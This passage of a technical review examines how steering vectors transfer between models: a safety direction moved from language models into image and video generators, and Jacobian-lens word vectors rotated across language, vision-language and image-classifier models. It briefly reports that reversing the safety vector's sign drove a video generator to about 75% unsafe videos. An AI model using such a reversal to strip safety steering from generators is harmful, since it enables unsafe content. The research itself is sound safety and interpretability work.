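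### A safety direction for image and video generators

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, transferred a safety direction from language models to image and video generators that had been developed separately. The sources were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. To move a direction into a generator, the team:

1. collected 1,000 pairs of prompts that describe nearly the same scene, one safely and one unsafely, and subtracted the source model's average activation on the unsafe prompts from its average on the safe ones;
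2. ran 27,000 harmless texts, from Wikipedia and from image captions, through the source model and the generator's text encoder, and fitted a mapping between the two;
3. mapped the direction, then set its length according to the typical size of activations in each model;
4. added the result to the activation of every token in the text encoder before the generator drew the image.

One pair of prompts, for instance, contrasts a man lying still on a pavement with a bloodied corpse in the same place. The anchor texts contained no such prompts, a safeguard that most of the safety transfers between language models lacked. But Wikipedia describes wars and murders, so the anchors may have covered violence better than the word "harmless" suggests.

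The table gives the percentage of unsafe images for 4,703 risky prompts, as judged by two automatic detectors. The number in brackets is the Fréchet inception distance (FID) on ordinary captions, which measures how far the statistics of the generated images are from those of a reference set. A lower FID means better images. The translated directions come from Llama.

| Steering | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
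|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% (29.2) | 28.6% (34.5) | 38.4% (31.5) | 30.4% (31.7) |
| Native vector | 8.5% (35.3) | 9.6% (43.5) | 16.3% (34.6) | 9.1% (42.1) |
| Translated, ridge | 11.0% (35.5) | 12.4% (42.4) | 17.1% (33.9) | 10.5% (42.2) |
| Translated, Procrustes | 3.8% (34.4) | 3.5% (49.1) | 8.7% (43.1) | 0.2% (73.5) |
| Random vector | 28.1% (31.8) | 29.9% (36.6) | 22.2% (42.1) | 17.1% (45.8) |

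With ridge regression, the translated direction recovered 85% to 96% of the native vector's effect and reduced image quality about as much. Armstrong and colleagues recovered only 54% for refusal, using anchors chosen without regard to the behaviour. Image captions resemble the prompts people give to image generators, so the anchors here may have covered the relevant directions better.

The random vector had almost no effect on the Flux models, but it achieved 73% of the native reduction in Qwen-Image and 62% in Z-Image-Turbo, which makes these figures less impressive for those two generators. By Syed's 50% rule, neither transfer would count as specific. But in Qwen-Image, the random vector did far more damage to ordinary images, raising the FID by 10.6, compared with 2.4 for the translated vector, so a comparison at equal damage, like Sadeghi and Becker's, would strongly favour the translated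 vector. In Z-Image-Turbo, the difference in damage was much smaller.

The Procrustes map appears to reduce unsafe images more than the native vector in every model, but in most models it also disrupts the images more. In Z-Image-Turbo, it nearly eliminated unsafe images but more than doubled the FID, and the images matched their captions much less well. Flux1-Schnell was the exception, with fewer unsafe images than under the native vector and slightly better quality. On 1,000 prompts from another benchmark, MMA-Diffusion, however, 7.6% of Flux1-Schnell's images were unsafe with the Procrustes map and 4.0% with the native vector.

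The team steered the video generator Wan2.2. With the vector's sign reversed, which pushes the generator towards unsafe content, about 75% of videos were unsafe, compared with 7% when the vector was applied with its original sign. This is the largest effect they describe, but it is not a comparison with the rate without steering. The reversal is still useful as a control, as it was for Vitenko's reasoning vector.

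In every generator, the vector enters the text encoder, and the mapping connects two networks that process text, although Poppi and colleagues describe this as transfer between models of different modalities. The text encoders in Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo are themselves Qwen models. The part that draws the image then responds to the steered encoding much as it would to a safer prompt. The results are good evidence that language models and separately trained text encoders have related directions for unsafe content, but they are not evidence that a network trained on images alone has such a direction.

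The experiments also provide no evidence that transfer improves with the size of the source model. When the team replaced the three sources with larger models from the same developers, the Qwen vector worked about as well as before. The vectors from the larger Llama and Mistral models suppressed less unsafe content but preserved image quality better, which may simply be because they were weaker.

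### The Jacobian lens

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, by Ross Murphy and Gabriel Brostow, reports the only one of these experiments whose target models never received text. Its steering vectors come from the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026 to study single language models. For each word, the lens finds the direction at a chosen layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later in the text.

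The calculation has two parts. The Jacobian J is a matrix that records how much each number in the final activation changes when each number at the chosen layer changes slightly. This varies from text to text, so Murphy and Brostow averaged it over 256 passages from Wikipedia. They then combined it with the word's unembedding u:

v = Jᵀ u

Suppose a model turns an activation (x, y) into (x + 2y, y) by the last layer, and the word "dog" has the unembedding (1, 0). The word's score is x + 2y. The Jacobian is [1 2; 0 1], which gives v = (1, 2). Adding a vector of length 1 in this direction raises the score by 2.24, while adding the unembedding itself, (1, 0), raises it by only 1.

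A vector found this way comes from the model's weights and gradients, unlike a difference of means, which comes from contrasting prompts. The vector points in the direction that increases one word's score fastest, whatever else it changes. Steering towards "dog" also raises the score of every word whose vector overlaps with that of "dog", such as "puppy".

Each model has one vector per word, so the words can serve as anchors. Murphy and Brostow fitted a Procrustes map on the vectors of some words and used it to translate the vectors of others. They call the map a rotation, but between models of unequal width, it can rotate only the part of the source space that it matches.

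### Rotations between language models

The first test used 17 language models from five families, in 56 ordered pairs of models from different families. Murphy and Brostow fitted each rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 words that shared no stem with those 6,000. They steered the target model towards a test word with the translated vector and recorded how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed. If the translation is good, these changes should resemble those caused by the native vector.

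With the rotation, the rank correlation between the two sets of side effects was 0.78 for steering halfway through the layers and 0.72 for steering near the end. Ridge regression, the best linear mapping in the comparison, scored 0.85 and 0.78, so the rotation achieved about 92% of its score at both depths. This percentage is relative to ridge regression, not to the native vector. A rotation fitted on mismatched words scored no better than zero.

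The intended effect also transferred. At the middle layer, the rotated vector made the test word the most likely of 2,500 candidates in 95.5% of cases, compared with 98.2% for the native vector and 91.7% for ridge regression.

Some of this similarity comes from the models' output vectors rather than from their middle layers. A linear mapping between unembeddings, without the Jacobian, scored 0.68 on a corresponding test. The Jacobian raised scores most early in the network. Between 20% and 33% of the way through, mappings that used it scored about 0.85, compared with 0.44 to 0.48 for those that used only unembeddings.

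Single words are easy to steer towards because the model already has a separate score for each. A smaller experiment in the same paper used seven personality traits in four chat models. Murphy and Brostow computed a difference of means for each trait and translated it with a rotation fitted on the models' activations for 6,000 isolated words, none of them related to the traits. The translated vectors moved the target model's behaviour in the intended direction and recovered 57% of the native effect, with a 95% interval from 38% to 78%.

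### Changing the object that a model sees or draws

Murphy and Brostow then transferred steering vectors for words from language models to three kinds of vision model. Qwen3-VL answers questions about images, SDXL generates images from text, and the image classifiers assign photographs to one of 1,000 categories. For Qwen3-VL and SDXL, the steering vector was the difference between the vectors for two words, such as "elephant" minus "dog". The table compares the results with those of the target model's own vector. In the last row, vectors from image classifiers steer language models instead.

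| Target | Measure | Rotation | Ridge regression | Native vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Names the new object | 87% | 84% | 99% |
| SDXL | Draws the new object | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| Image classifiers | Rise in the class's relative score | 3.1 | 3.7 | 13.5 |
| Language models | Rise in the word's relative score | 3.1 | 3.7 | 15.7 |

In Qwen3-VL, the researchers added the transferred vector to the image patches between the image encoder and the language part of the model. For a stricter test, they placed two photographs of the same kind of object side by side and steered only one half. The model named the new object in only that half in 92% of tests, compared with 100% using Qwen3-VL's own vector, 0.05% without steering, and 0% using a rotation fitted on mismatched words. It did so in 90% of tests when that half held a real photograph of the new object instead. The vector therefore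 acts on the part of the image where it is added, rather than making the model name the new object everywhere.

It is harder to tell whether the model represents an elephant or has only become more likely to write the word. The vector is defined as the direction that raises the word's score, so we would expect it to make the model name the object. When Murphy and Brostow added the same difference to blank images, the model still named the new object in 26% to 32% of cases, which suggests some direct effect on the answer. But they also asked ten questions that don't name the object, such as whether it is alive or has wheels. Where the right answers for the two objects differed, the steered model answered as if the new object were present 74% of the time, compared with 6% without steering. Writing the object's name in the prompt produced such answers only 17% to 21% of the time.

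These results are evidence that Qwen3-VL shares structure with language models it was not built from, including three trained only on text. They are weaker evidence about vision, because Qwen3-VL was trained on images paired with text, and its visual word vectors all come from multiplying its output word vectors by the same matrix, Jᵀ. This means the relations between words in the language part can carry over into the image encoder's space. A ridge mapping based on plain unembeddings did nearly as well as one based on the Jacobian lens (78% compared with 84%).

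Language statistics alone account for part of the effect. After a rotation, GloVe vectors, which come from counting how often words occur near each other, made Qwen3-VL name the new object in 51% of tests. GloVe vectors have only 300 dimensions, and when Murphy and Brostow limited their own rotation to 300 dimensions, its success rate fell from 87% to 74%. The language models therefore contribute something beyond co-occurrence counts, but less than a comparison with random vectors would suggest.

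For SDXL, the new object appeared in 55% of images, which is 62% of the rate with SDXL's own vector. Controls produced it in at most 0.2%, and GloVe vectors reached 43%. On 229 further classes, with all settings fixed in advance, the rate fell to 26% with the rotation and 32% with ridge regression. As in Poppi and colleagues' experiment, the vectors were inserted into the generator's text encoders. Those encoders were trained to match captions with images, so they are not purely textual, but the transfer was still from one text-processing network to another.

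### Image classifiers trained without text

The image classifiers provide a cleaner test because they were trained without access to words. Murphy and Brostow used 19 vision transformers trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories, each identified only by a number. They attached the names afterwards to match each category with the corresponding word in a language model. They fitted the rotations on nearly 600 categories, excluding close relatives of the 120 categories held out for testing.

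Transfer worked in both directions in all 437 pairs of a classifier and a language model. Transferred vectors raised the log odds of the intended category, relative to a typical other one, by an average of 3.1, which multiplies the odds by about 22. The native vector's gain was 13.5, which multiplies the odds by more than 700,000. Transferred vectors recovered 23% of the native gain in log odds from language models to classifiers and 20% the other way. Rotations fitted on mismatched categories had almost no effect.

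About two thirds of the gain also went equally to related categories, as would happen if a vector for one breed of dog raised the scores of all dogs. The intended category gained more than any of its closest relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. The language and vision models thus agree reasonably well on broad groups of categories but only slightly on the distinctions within them.

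Of all the steering experiments, this one bears most directly on the platonic representation hypothesis, because the classifiers weren't trained on which words go together. It supports a weak form of the hypothesis. The classifiers and language models have learned some of the same relations between things, and these relations affect how both behave. But if the models had fully converged, a linear mapping would recover far more than a quarter of the native effect. Language also influenced which distinctions the classifiers had to learn, because ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English word meanings.

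The result also holds without the Jacobian lens. When Murphy and Brostow rotated ordinary activations instead, recovery was 26% from language models to classifiers and 44% from classifiers to language models, each relative to the target's own activation vector.

### Vision models that learned without labels

The method failed for DINOv2 and DINOv3, two families of vision models trained on images without labels. These models have no categories to score, so Murphy and Brostow trained a linear classifier on top of each and applied the Jacobian lens through it. They then compared which categories had similar vectors, without steering the models. The overlap in nearest neighbours with language models was 0.140, on a scale where chance gives zero. That is lower than the 0.174 they got after replacing the vision model's layers with random ones and retraining the classifier. Larger models also had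 less overlap.

The same models' activations did resemble those of language models, with an overlap of 0.215. The models therefore fit the platonic representation hypothesis when compared by their activations, but not when compared by how changes in activations affect the output. This limits the paper's broader claim that models converge in how they use their representations. The test may be unfair, however, because the linear classifier was not part of the original training, so the earlier layers were never trained to influence its scores in an orderly way.

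CLIP and SigLIP2, which learn by matching images with captions, gave a similar result. Their word vectors agreed with those of language models mainly because of their text encoders. Once Murphy and Brostow statistically removed the text encoders' contribution, little agreement remained.

They conclude that a model needs training that runs all the way to a meaningful output, such as words or categories. Their result with V-JEPA 2 complicates this. This video model also learned without labels, and its developers later added a classifier for 174 actions without changing the rest of the model. Rotations moved vectors in both directions between V-JEPA 2 and two ordinary video classifiers about as well as ridge regression did. Its classifier has four attention layers before the linear one, which might explain the difference from DINO. The test was also easier, because it paired V-JEPA 2 with video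 models that classify the same actions, not with language models.

### When a rotation is enough

Surprisingly, a rotation did almost as well as an unrestricted linear mapping in many of these tests. Murphy and Brostow give a mathematical condition for this, based on each model's Gram matrix, which is the table of dot products between all pairs of its word vectors. One model's word vectors are a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of another's exactly when their Gram matrices are proportional.

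The Gram matrix also describes the side effects of steering. To a first approximation, steering towards word s changes the score of word t in proportion to v_t · v_s divided by the length of v_s. If three words have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in model A, steering towards the first or the second raises the third word's score by the same amount. The same holds in model B if its vectors are rotated to (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−1, 1). If B also stretches one coordinate, giving (0, 3), (−1, 0) and (−1, 3), steering towards the first word raises the third word's score three times as much as steering towards the second, so no rotation can relate the two models.

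So a rotation is enough precisely when the two models respond to steering in the same way. The proof mostly restates the question, because it doesn't explain why separately trained models should respond alike.

The second part of the argument concerns whether the angles between a model's word vectors mean anything. They would be arbitrary if researchers could stretch the model's activations and undo the stretch in the next layer, but normalization prevents this. RMSNorm divides each activation by its length, and a stretch changes the lengths of different activations by different factors. For example, doubling the first coordinate turns (1, 0) into (2, 0) and (1, 1) into (2, 1). After the model normalizes both and the next layer halves the first coordinate, the results are 0.50 and 0.63 times what they would have been without the stretch. No fixed matrix can correct both. Only rotations and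 uniform rescaling leave the model's function unchanged, which is the converse of the theorem that Ashkboos and colleagues used to rotate whole networks. LayerNorm allows one further change, but it doesn't affect the word vectors.

Normalization fixes the angles within each model, but it cannot make the angles in two models agree. Murphy and Brostow acknowledge this and conjecture that networks trained on different views of the same world learn the same relations between concepts. Their Gram matrices would then agree, and a rotation would connect them. On this account, the platonic representation hypothesis would explain why the rotations work, but their success does not prove the hypothesis, since models could have similar Gram matrices for other reasons, such as learning from similar text.

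Training vision transformers without normalization layers did not reduce the rotation's share of the best linear mapping's effect. But the replacement function, Dynamic Tanh, also rules out stretching some coordinates more than others, so the experiment cannot show whether this restriction matters.

The measured agreement is also only partial. When Murphy and Brostow steered language models from different families with each model's own word vectors, the side effects correlated at about 0.44 to 0.51. The translated vectors score higher, at 0.72 to 0.78, because that test compares two vectors inside the same target model, whose later layers produce the side effects in both cases. The test therefore measures the translation's accuracy and overstates how similarly the two models respond.

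Most of the remaining gap between the rotation and ridge regression comes from differences in scale. When Murphy and Brostow evened out the variance within each model before rotating and restored the target's variance afterward, the correlations between language models rose to 0.84 and 0.77, nearly matching those of ridge regression. The relation between the models is therefore closer to linear than to rigid, as in the experiments by Bosco and Srinivasan and by Shang and colleagues.
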